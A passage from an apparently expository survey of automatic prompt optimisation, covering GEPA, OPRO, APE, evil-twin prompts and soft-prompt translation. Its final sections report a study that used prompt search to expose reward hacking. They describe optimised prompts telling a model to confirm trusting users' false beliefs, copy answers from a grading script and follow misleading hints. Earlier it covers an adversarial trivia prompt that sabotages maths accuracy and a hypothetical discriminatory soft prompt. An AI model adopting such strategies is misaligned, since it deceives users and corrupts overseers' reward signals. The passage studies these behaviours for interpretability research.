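5. The system runs again on the same three examples with the new version. If the score improves, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole comparison set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the comparison set. The writer's instructions in step 4 are to include any general strategy that worked, along with specialised facts about the task, since the executor may not have them later. This encourages long, descriptive prompts.

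In step 1, GEPA does not just pick the candidate with the best average score. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and the comparison set has four questions, each scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

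GEPA leaves out C, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps B, the only candidate that solves question 4. A has the top score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. The search can then build on B's solution to question 4 even though A has the better average. In a test with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this rule gave an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the search always revised the candidate with the best average and 48.8 for the starting prompts.

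One task, HotpotQA, has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search just told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is much longer and includes this line, where "summary_1" is the name of that summary:

> Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1.

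The prompt also gives examples. In one, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region. A person who had never seen the task could do it from this prompt, but not from "imentariesariesaryary" or even "Absolutely".

### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights and learns only from scores. The other tasks were following unusual output constraints (IFBench), finding evidence for claims (HoVer), getting help from an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA), and solving two sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows how GPT-4.1 Mini did with prompts that Qwen3 8B wrote for itself.

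| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompts | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompts | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
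| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and by about six points on average. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by six points, but that test has only 30 problems, each asked five times, so the lead amounts to about two problems.

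GEPA's largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback listed the documents that the system had failed to find. GRPO did not get this information. The comparison therefore measures the value of written feedback as well as of changing prompts instead of weights. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the prompts are readable and why they work

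This kind of search finds prompts that are both readable and effective if the writer favours fluent text and the executor responds to the meaning of that text. A search can meet one of these conditions without the other.

A language model that drafts an instruction gives ordinary prose a high probability and gibberish almost none. This supplies the prior that a search by score alone leaves out. Zhou and colleagues describe APE's drafting in similar terms, as approximate sampling from

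> P(instruction | examples, high score)

The language model writes fluent drafts, and the examples keep them close to the task. The selected prompt is one of the 50 drafts, so it is readable if they all are.

Generating candidates with a language model doesn't guarantee readable prompts, as RLPrompt's nonsensical ones show. Deng and colleagues train part of RLPrompt's generator, whereas APE, OPRO and GEPA leave the model that writes the prompts unchanged, so it keeps its tendency to write fluent text throughout the search.

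The search would return a fluent prompt even if the executor ignored meaning, because the writer proposes almost nothing else. Prompts would then score differently for reasons other than the instruction, such as a shift in the balance between label words. So a readable result is mainly evidence about the writer, with little bearing on the executor.

The last column of GEPA's results is better evidence about the executor. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from its own prompts. The two models come from different companies, so a quirk of Qwen's weights is unlikely to explain the gain, but both could use the same advice about search queries. Transfer alone doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 Mini used the advice, since nonsense evil twins found on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 to some extent. One could test this directly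 by rewording GEPA's prompts, or by reversing a rule in them and checking whether the queries change accordingly.

### When the writer or the executor is small

Zhou and colleagues compared eight OpenAI models as writers for APE. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones wrote better drafts on average. When asked for an instruction to form plurals, the largest InstructGPT model wrote 250 drafts that all worked reasonably well, but on a harder task half its drafts were off-topic. The small models still wrote some good instructions, and APE could find them, though less efficiently, by sampling enough drafts.

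OPRO did worse with weak models. Zhang and colleagues used the same model as writer and executor and searched for a phrase to put at the start of the model's answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's phrase | Phrase found by OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
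| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 | "Let's think about" |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 | A long sentence about precision in school mathematics |

OPRO did worse than the standard phrase on three of the four open models. For two sizes of Llama 2, the search selected "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school arithmetic. This phrase raised the smaller model's score by almost six points, but the larger model scored 11 points lower with it than with the standard phrase.

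The writer also has to follow a prompt that asks it for better instructions. When Zhang and colleagues worded this request in four ways for Llama 2 13B, the final accuracy ranged from 10.4 to 31.2 percent. One search ended with "Congratulations! You're a math genius!", which scored 17.6 percent. In a preliminary test, they gave the model several pairs of numbers with scores and asked for a better pair. It replied that gradient descent was not working and gave no numbers.

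These results don't show whether the writer or the executor was at fault, because both were the same weak model. Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama 2 13B as the writer with Gemini Pro as the executor, and report a 5 percent increase in accuracy. They first take this as evidence that the small executor had limited the search, then conclude that a better executor makes little difference. Gemini Pro is much better at arithmetic whatever the prompt, so the increase can't show which role was at fault either. A proper test would pair each of several writers with each of several executors and compare the pairs' gains over a fixed human prompt.

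Factors other than the writer's size also matter. Qwen3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but in GEPA it both wrote the prompts and performed the tasks, and it gained 9.6 points on average. It is newer and was trained differently, and GEPA gives the writer much more information than OPRO does. Either difference could explain the better result.

How the writer revises the prompt can also matter when the executor is small. In *Modular Prompt Optimization*, Sharma and Henley (2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on science questions and MMLU. TextGrad, a method that revises a prompt using written criticism, changed accuracy by less than one point in each of the four tests and lowered it in three. Their own method keeps the prompt divided into five sections: role, context, task, constraints and output format. A model suggests improvements to each section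 separately, and another step removes repetition. This raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Sharma and Henley suggest that rewriting a whole prompt at once can alter important information, and that small models particularly benefit from explicit structure.

### Model-written prompts on RoBERTa

Nonsense prompts found for RoBERTa are usually compared with instructions written for chat models. Both the search method and the target model differ in this comparison, so separating their effects requires nonsense prompts found for chat models, such as the evil twins on Vicuna, and readable prompts that a language model has written for an encoder.

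Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue for Prompting*, provide a case of the latter. They had GPT-4 write prompts for RoBERTa-large and kept RoBERTa's weights fixed. The prompts were not instructions but invented reviews with labels, such as "a cinematic delight that wins the hearts of the audience", followed by "Sentiment: positive". GPT-4 first saw a few real reviews and wrote similar ones, then revised them as it saw more. Li and colleagues scored each prompt with

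> λ<sub>1</sub> × (total gap between right and wrong label words) + λ<sub>2</sub> × (total entropy of the predictions)

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the weight of each part. The gap works much as in RLPrompt's reward, and the entropy term discourages extreme confidence in one label. From 60 prompts per dataset, they kept the 15 with the highest scores. They then trained a small network to choose prompts for each new review and combined RoBERTa's predictions from several of them.

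The table shows accuracy in percent for four datasets of positive and negative reviews.

| Method on RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | MR | CR | Yelp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 82.8 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 81.6 |
| Written instructions | 89.0 | 85.2 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| RLPrompt | 90.9 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4's reviews, combined | 93.6 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 91.8 |

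The readable prompts beat RLPrompt on every dataset, but their scores came from combining several predictions, while RLPrompt used a single prompt. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4's reviews one at a time. Averaged over the four datasets, single reviews scored 89.0 percent in one test and 86.8 percent in another, which is one to four points below RLPrompt and well above the manual prompts. RoBERTa can therefore do nearly as well with fluent, relevant text as with the best nonsense, at least for sentiment.

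This doesn't mean that RoBERTa followed the prompts, because an example review shows the format of the task and mentions a label but contains no instruction. Most of the chosen reviews are negative (11 of 15 for SST-2 and 12 of 15 for MR), possibly because negative examples offset a bias towards "positive", as negative words seemed to do in the prompts that Shi and colleagues found for GPT-2.

Readable prompts also did not always transfer well between models. When Li and colleagues selected prompts using the smaller RoBERTa-base and then used them on RoBERTa-large, accuracy on SST-2 was 83.3 percent. This was ten points lower than with prompts selected on RoBERTa-large and about the same as with the manual prompt.

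The table puts these results together with those for chat models.

| Search method | RoBERTa-large (encoder) | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Mostly nonsense. RLPrompt averages 90.3% on four review datasets, against 81.6% for manual prompts. | Nonsense. Evil twins closely reproduce Vicuna's replies to readable prompts. RLPrompt scores 67.5% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 69.6% for one worked example. |
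| Model-written | Example reviews: readable, averaging 91.8% when combined and 87–89% singly. Instructions: empty. | Readable instructions. GEPA raises GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2. |

Li and colleagues didn't have GPT-4 write instructions for RoBERTa, so the table has no result for that combination. It would be easy to get one by running APE with a current chat model as the writer and RoBERTa-large as the executor. The results would probably vary a lot between tasks, since the human-written instructions averaged 84.9 percent on these datasets but did badly on AG's News.

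The search method, not the target model, determines whether the prompts are readable. The target model affects how much a readable prompt helps and whether it helps because of its meaning.

### Fluent but odd prompts

Some model-written prompts are easy to read and still make no sense for the task. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 write their own system messages to improve their answers to GSM8K problems. For Llama 2 70B, one search chose a *Star Trek*-style message telling the model to "plot a course through this turbulence", and the answer was to begin with "Captain's Log".

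Battle and Gollapudi conclude that an affinity for *Star Trek* can improve the model's mathematical reasoning, but their figures don't support this. With the message, the model scored 66 percent on the 50 questions used to choose it and 52 percent on 50 others. With no system message, it scored 60 percent on those other questions. The eight-point difference is only four questions, so the message may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

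The same is true of their automatic prompts in general. Battle and Gollapudi ran the search for each of the three models with four numbers of questions. On the questions not used in the search, the chosen prompt did better than no system message in three of the twelve cases, equally well in three and worse in six. In their own comparison, they used encouraging messages such as "This will be fun!" instead of no system message, and averaged over all the questions, including those used to choose the prompts.

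The strangest prompt instructed Mistral 7B to output "even" or "odd" depending on the sum of two numbers. Following it would have meant failing nearly every problem, but Mistral scored 39 percent with this message and 35 percent without one. The input also included four arithmetic problems with numerical answers, and the model evidently inferred the task from these. Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant templates had a similarly small effect when examples were available. A search by score can't detect that an instruction is wrong if the instruction doesn't affect the executor's answers.

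An odd prompt can also have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The new prompts could add trivia but had to keep the original task and everything needed to solve it. GEPA produced a polite instruction with remarks about honey never spoiling, the length of the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent.

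Most of the failed replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the number, so the model may have solved many of these problems without putting the answer in the required place. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of trivia and a strict format, since the same format caused no such trouble in the original prompt. Every sentence of the trivia prompt is easy to understand, but a reader could hardly have predicted its effect. Researchers can change the score in other ways to look for other behaviour, including reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

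## What an eliciting prompt explains about a model

An eliciting prompt is a prompt that brings out a particular behaviour in a model. The trivia prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics is one example. Someone who finds such a prompt might make any of three claims about it:

- Sufficiency: adding the prompt is enough to produce the behaviour.
- Meaning: the prompt produces the behaviour because of what it means.
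- Same reason: when the model shows the behaviour without the prompt, it does so for the reason that the prompt gives.

### The evidence each claim needs

Sufficiency is the easiest to test. Researchers run the model with and without the prompt on inputs that the search did not use, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Some prompts fail even this test, such as the *Star Trek* message for Llama 2 70B, which didn't help on new questions.

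The meaning claim needs experiments that reword the prompt or change what it means, like the tests of whether a model follows a prompt.

Showing that a behavior happens for the same reason with and without a prompt requires evidence from the model without the prompt. Suppose a chat model often praises bad poems, and the system message "Flatter the user" makes it praise them more. The message probably works because of its meaning, but without it, the model might praise bad poems because it is a poor judge of poetry. One could test this by showing the model the same poems twice without the message, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The model should give higher marks to the poems presented as the user's if it flatters users, and about the same marks to both if it is just a poor judge.

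The three claims apply to nonsense prompts as well as to plain instructions. In an example from Melamed and colleagues, the nonsense prompt "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" leads the chat model Vicuna to nearly the same replies as the plain instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil." They call the nonsense prompt the instruction's "evil twin".

The plain instruction is sufficient, and the twin is nearly sufficient. The KL divergence between them, which measures how much their reply probabilities differ, is only 3.7.

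The meaning claim is very plausible for the plain instruction but only partly plausible for the twin. The twin contains "Aerate soil", which is ordinary English, "ways" inside a longer string, and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", but nobody can say what "Argaacter" contributes. One could replace "soil" with "wine" in both prompts and check whether Vicuna starts writing about wine, but this would test only one word of the twin.

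Neither prompt supports the claim that the model produces the same output elsewhere for the same reason. Suppose a user complains about a waterlogged lawn, and Vicuna suggests spiking it with a fork and brushing in sand. Vicuna has named two ways to aerate soil without being instructed to. The plain instruction describes what the model did, but the user's complaint caused it.

### Why outputs alone can't decide

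If a readable prompt and a nonsense prompt produce the same outputs, the outputs can't show which of them better describes what the model is doing. Suppose an observer has replies *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub> and wants to compare prompts *p* and *q*. The evidence in favour of *p* is

> [log P(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *p*) − log P(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *q*)] + … + [log P(*d*<sub>*n*</sub> | *p*) − log P(*d*<sub>*n*</sub> | *q*)]

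If both prompts give every reply the same probability, each bracket is zero, and collecting more replies doesn't help.

Real evil twins are not exact. The KL divergence is the average value of the bracket over replies to the original prompt. With a divergence of 3.7, the original makes a typical reply about 40 times (*e*<sup>3.7</sup>) as probable as the twin does. Someone who could compute Vicuna's probabilities would soon work out which of the two prompts was in the input. But an investigator normally knows which prompt was used, and wants to know what it does inside the model.

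Comparing outputs is also a bad way to choose between descriptions. Given Vicuna's replies to the soil instruction, GPT-4 guessed that the instruction was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This describes the topic well, but its KL divergence from the original is 19.4. In the five examples at the start of Melamed and colleagues' paper, the divergence is between 1.6 and 4.4 for the unreadable twins and between 12.9 and 19.4 for GPT-4's readable guesses. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the outputs would therefore select the unreadable twin in all five examples.

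A preference for likely questions, like the prior used in work on recovering questions from answers, would favour the readable prompt. This is reasonable for guessing what a person typed. It doesn't help with the claim about meaning, because how likely a person was to write a prompt doesn't affect which of its properties the model responds to.

The problem also arises when both prompts are readable. In Webson and Pavlick's experiment, T0++ judged entailment about equally well when the template asked whether a sentence was grammatical and when it asked whether a conclusion was justified. The accuracy figures don't show which question, if either, the model was answering.

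### Tests that can decide

The argument from non-uniqueness applies only to the prompts when they are used unchanged. Two prompts that lead to the same replies can have very different effects once someone edits them or adds other text. The table shows four tests for the soil instruction.

| Test | Example | What should happen if the meaning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Give two methods of aerating soil." | The advice stays much the same |
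| Deletion | "Name ways to aerate soil." | The topic stays, but the number of methods varies |
| Reversal | "Name two ways to compact soil." | The advice becomes the opposite |
| New input | "I grow tomatoes in pots. Name two ways to aerate soil." | The methods suit pots |

Reversal is usually the most demanding test. Almost any damage to a prompt can make a behaviour disappear, but few changes produce the opposite behaviour, so a successful reversal is hard to explain unless the prompt acts through its meaning. A failed reversal is less informative, because the experiments with "not" suggest that a word can act through its meaning and still be too weak to change the answer.

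Deleting a piece of text can show that it is necessary, but not why. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues searched for short texts that would make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. For a picture of a surfer inside a wave, the search returned "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest". A reader would probably keep "surfing" and delete the last two strings. "Nbappinterest" and "assaulted" were unnecessary, but "regrann" was essential because it helped keep a second person out of the picture and the surfboard in one piece.

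Wen and colleagues describe "regrann" as seemingly unrelated to the picture. It is also the name of an app for reposting Instagram photos, so the generator may have learned to associate it with a certain kind of photograph. If so, the token only looks meaningless because the reader lacks that association. One could test this by replacing the token with the name of a similar app or adding it to prompts for other subjects. Deleting it can't confirm the association.

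Researchers can use the paraphrase test only on the readable parts of a nonsense prompt. They can't use any of the tests that edit words on a soft prompt, because it consists of tuned vectors rather than words. To test an explanation of a soft prompt, they first have to turn the prompt into text.

### Prompt waywardness

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token in the model's vocabulary. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that this can be misleading. They tuned soft prompts that solved one task even though the nearest text described another task or was computer code.

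They used GPT-2 large, with its weights fixed, and five classification tasks. For each task, they tried 62 unrelated target texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Tuning started from the embeddings of the target text and minimised

> task loss + γ × (squared distance from the target text's embeddings) / *L*

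where *L* is the number of vectors in the prompt. The task loss is low when the model gives the right answers. The other term keeps the vectors close to the target text, and γ, usually 0.01, sets how much this matters. With γ at zero, the method is ordinary soft-prompt tuning.

The table shows averages over all target texts and three random seeds. The last column measures how many words the nearest text shares with the target text, where 100 means a complete match.

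| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt near unrelated text | Match with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

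One soft prompt sorted 89.2 percent of news stories correctly, though its nearest text was, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The nearest text to another soft prompt, used for film reviews, was a C++ function that keeps a number within limits.

This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest token. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1), and the nearest token was the one with the highest dot product, the rule Khashabi and colleagues used. The vector (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 for "good" and 0.2 for "bad", so it translates as "good". So does (0.9, 0.8). But the model receives the vector's numbers and can respond quite differently to the two vectors. GPT-2 large has 1,280 numbers per vector and 36 layers that can amplify small differences, so there are many ways to adjust a vector to solve a task without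 changing its nearest token.

The effect was stronger in larger models. On SST-2, when prompts were kept near unrelated text, the smallest GPT-2 lost about 1.2 percent of its accuracy and the largest lost 0.2 percent. The effect was weaker with very short prompts. When a prompt had only four vectors, the nearest text matched less than 60 percent of the target, probably because the vectors had to move further to solve the task.

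Khashabi and colleagues also tried target texts that correctly described the task. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percent, about as much as with unrelated texts. They take this as further evidence that soft prompts have little to do with the text they resemble. But all these prompts scored within a few percent of the best achievable score, so a correct description could not have helped much. A better test would measure whether tuning needs fewer examples when it starts from a correct description.

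The experiment shows only that the nearest text can be wrong. The researchers planted the unrelated text, which an ordinary training run wouldn't do, but this reduced accuracy so little that someone else could do it on purpose. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest text describes a fair procedure, but its vectors produce rankings that discriminate against a minority.

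Prompts made of real tokens have no hidden content of this kind, because the model receives exactly the embeddings of the tokens that the reader sees. A readable prompt can still work for reasons that aren't apparent from its text.

### Translating soft prompts with a trained model

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 539 language tasks, such as summarising a text or choosing between two answers. Every task came with human-written instructions. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to take a task's soft prompt as input and write its instructions.

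A fluent translation could be just a plausible guess, so the translations were tested in several ways on 96 tasks the translator had not seen. The main test used each translation as a prompt for the original Llama model and scored the result with ROUGE-L, which compares the model's output with the correct output by their longest shared sequence of words and ranges from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translations 0.22. About 84 percent of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47 percent for InSPEcT, an earlier method that has the model describe its own soft prompts without further training.

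Kongsomjit and colleagues report that 32 percent of the soft prompt's performance survives translation. Even a translator that perfectly reproduced the human-written instructions would lose about two thirds of the performance, because those instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. The soft prompts had probably learned other things from their 450 training examples, such as how long the answers should be and how to format them, which the instructions may not have specified.

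For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues sampled ten translations and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. This selection also helped, raising the translator's score from 0.18 to 0.22. The gain comes from trying several texts on the task, much as in APE, and not from translating the soft prompt more accurately.

The translations also scored at least as well on GPT-4o mini, a model from a different company, as they did on Llama. InSPEcT's descriptions did worse than the generic prompt on GPT-4o mini. The translations are therefore usable English instructions, but the soft prompt may not have worked in the way they describe.

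The last check used seven classification datasets from outside the collection, and the translator named the relevant classes for six. For SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades, it wrote an instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". The instruction is as fluent as the correct translations, so a reader without the original data could not have told that it was wrong.

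A more basic limit is that the translator learned from descriptions of tasks, so its translations can describe what a soft prompt is for but not how the model solves the task. A second translator, trained only on classification, correctly listed the five classes "compassion, sorrow, mercy, pity, empathy" for a soft prompt with which the model classified only 41 percent of sentences correctly. The translation did not explain why the model was usually wrong.

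A translation method also needs a control to show that its text comes from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes one. The study tuned one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL 8B, a chat model that also accepts images, find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. To translate a soft prompt, the researchers did the following:

1. With the soft prompt in place, they asked the model to describe the objects to be found in each training image.
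2. They had the model condense these descriptions into one instruction.
3. They removed the soft prompt and tested the model with the instruction alone.

The control repeated all this with no soft prompt in the first step. On a 0-to-100 measure of how accurately the model locates objects, the translated instructions averaged 12.5 and the control instructions 12.2. Nearly all of the performance therefore came from showing the model the training images. Results also varied by 20 to 28 percent between random seeds, so the remaining 0.3 points could be chance. The translated instructions were useful prompts, but there is little evidence that they describe what the soft prompt had learned.

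### Prompts that describe reward hacking

Explanations matter more when the behaviour is unwanted and its cause is hard to see. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, the strategy ends up in the weights. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll asked whether a prompt search could expose such strategies. They kept the weights fixed and used GEPA, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, to optimise for the same flawed reward. Any strategy the search learns must then be somewhere in the prompt.

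They built three environments with rewards that a model could exploit:

- In Hinted MMLU, half the exam questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward pays for following the hint where there is one, and for the correct answer otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from earlier conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The reward pays for agreeing with the trusting users.
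- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward.

In each case, the search optimizes a reward that differs from what the designers want. For example, if 50 of 100 Hinted MMLU questions have hints that point to wrong answers, a model that answers all 100 correctly earns 50 points, while a model that follows every hint and gets the rest right earns 100 points with only 50 correct answers.

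Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models that reinforcement learning had trained on the same rewards. They checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. In all three environments, among models that exploited the reward at similar rates, the prompts described the strategy in a large majority of cases, and the reasoning did so less consistently.

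The difference was clearest in Targeted Sycophancy. One GEPA prompt told the model to first read the notes on the user. If they showed that the user consulted doctors or lawyers or checked facts, the model was to debunk the user's suspicion. If they showed that the user followed advice without review, it was to confirm the suspicion and cite security reports or advanced technology. The trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

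The comparison with written reasoning favours prompts in two ways. First, Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first. They note that in programming tasks, where an exploit takes planning, the reasoning usually reveals it. Second, the search keeps a prompt only if it contains something that raises the rate of exploitation. Written reasoning need not contain anything that does this, because the trained weights can produce the behaviour by themselves.

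### Deleting the exploit

The study then applied a form of the deletion test, using a language model to remove the instructions that described the exploit. In the sycophancy example, the remaining instructions were to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite causes such as stress or fatigue, and recommend professional help. Models given the edited prompts generally exploited the reward less often, earned less of the flawed reward, and did better by the standard the designers cared about.

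These results show that the prompt is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and they give good support to the claim that it works through its meaning. Much of the behaviour depended on the deleted passages, which described it in plain English, so the simplest explanation is that the model was following them. A stricter test would be to swap the two instructions, telling the model to debunk the suspicions of trusting users and confirm those of sceptical ones, and see whether its replies swap too.

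However, some prompts still produced a reduced amount of the behaviour after the deletion. Biddulph and Carroll found several kinds of leftover text that caused it:

- Examples of the behaviour can teach it even if no sentence describes it.
- In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a Python script that graded the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the answer from the script more often.
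- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Each of these phrases is easy to read, but none openly describes the behaviour it leads to. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot such phrases, since there is only one prompt to inspect. This seems right if the person already knows the exploit, but otherwise the sentence about a grading script could pass as harmless background. Measuring the behaviour after the deletion would catch the problem, but only if someone has thought to measure that behaviour.

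### What a prompt can leave out

In two of the three environments, no GEPA prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The search may have been too weak, or some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words. Either way, the prompt leaves part of the trained model's success unexplained, and that part could include a strategy nobody has identified.

A prompt also doesn't have to mention what the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for an assessment "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often skipped the criticism even before any search. Skipping it already increased the flawed reward, so the search gained little by adding an instruction to skip it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The same could happen in practice with a model that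 already has a bad habit, and the prompt found for it would look harmless.

The starting prompt also affects what a search finds. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt for the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 percent during the search. A search that can lower its own score can also miss an exploit, so a prompt that describes no exploit is weak evidence that the reward has none.

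The method depends on the writer continuing to produce readable text. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and expect this to continue unless someone specifically trains the writer to be unreadable. But training the writer by reinforcement learning, which they list as a promising way to close the gap in reward, might make its prompts unreadable without anyone intending it. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts that improve another model's performance. If the reward depends only on that performance, nothing in it keeps the prompts readable, as was the case with the small layer that RLPrompt trains. A writer that starts out fluent might stay fluent, but this would have to be tested.

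### Explaining one model with another model's prompt

GEPA's prompt and a model trained by reinforcement learning are optimized for the same reward, so the prompt may help explain the trained model, depending on what one wants to explain.

To find flaws in the reward, it is enough for a prompt to be sufficient to elicit the behaviour. A prompt that earns a high reward by describing an exploit proves that the exploit exists, regardless of how other models behave. Such prompts can also reveal details of the reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, replies earned reward for suggesting that sceptical users talk to a human, and the prompts often told the model to direct these users to mental health professionals.

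An eliciting prompt explains the trained model only if the prompted and trained models behave as they do for the same reason, and a shared reward is not enough to establish that. Suppose the prompt tells the model to confirm a user's suspicions if the user follows advice without review. The trained model might instead have learned to confirm suspicions when the tone of the notes is warm. The table shows what each rule predicts.

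| Notes on the user | Rule in the prompt | Rule based on tone |
|---|---|---|
| Checks advice, wary tone | Debunk | Debunk |
| Follows advice without review, warm tone | Confirm | Confirm |
| Checks advice, warm tone | Debunk | Confirm |
| Follows advice without review, wary tone | Confirm | Debunk |

If the training data contained only users like those in the top two rows, both rules would earn the same reward, and the model could learn either one through reinforcement learning. Researchers could tell which it learned by giving the trained model users like those in the bottom two rows, which is the new-input test applied to a model that never receives the prompt. If the prompt's rule predicts the trained model's replies in many such cases, it explains the model's behaviour well, even though the model learned the rule through training.

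Biddulph and Carroll tie the prompt more closely to the trained model by showing GEPA examples of that model's replies. This raises the reward that GEPA's prompts earn, even when the examples leave out the model's reasoning. The resulting prompt partly describes this particular model. But it is still based on outputs, and the two rules about users would produce the same examples if the users came only from the top two rows.

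Commenters on the study suggested repeating the search with different random seeds as a further check. If the prompts all state the same rule, the reward probably favours that rule strongly, and the trained model is more likely to have learned it. If the prompts state different rules, several strategies earn the reward, and the trained model could be using any of them.

The other suggestion was to give the trained model and the prompted model the same inputs, subtract one's average internal activity from the other's, and use interpretability tools to describe the difference. This could point to something the prompt misses, but a difference in internal activity wouldn't be enough to show that the prompt's explanation is wrong. Evil twins produce clearly different internal states from the original prompts in a model's middle layers and still lead to nearly the same output. The difference would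 be a reason to look for inputs on which the two models behave differently, and only those inputs would show that the explanation is wrong.
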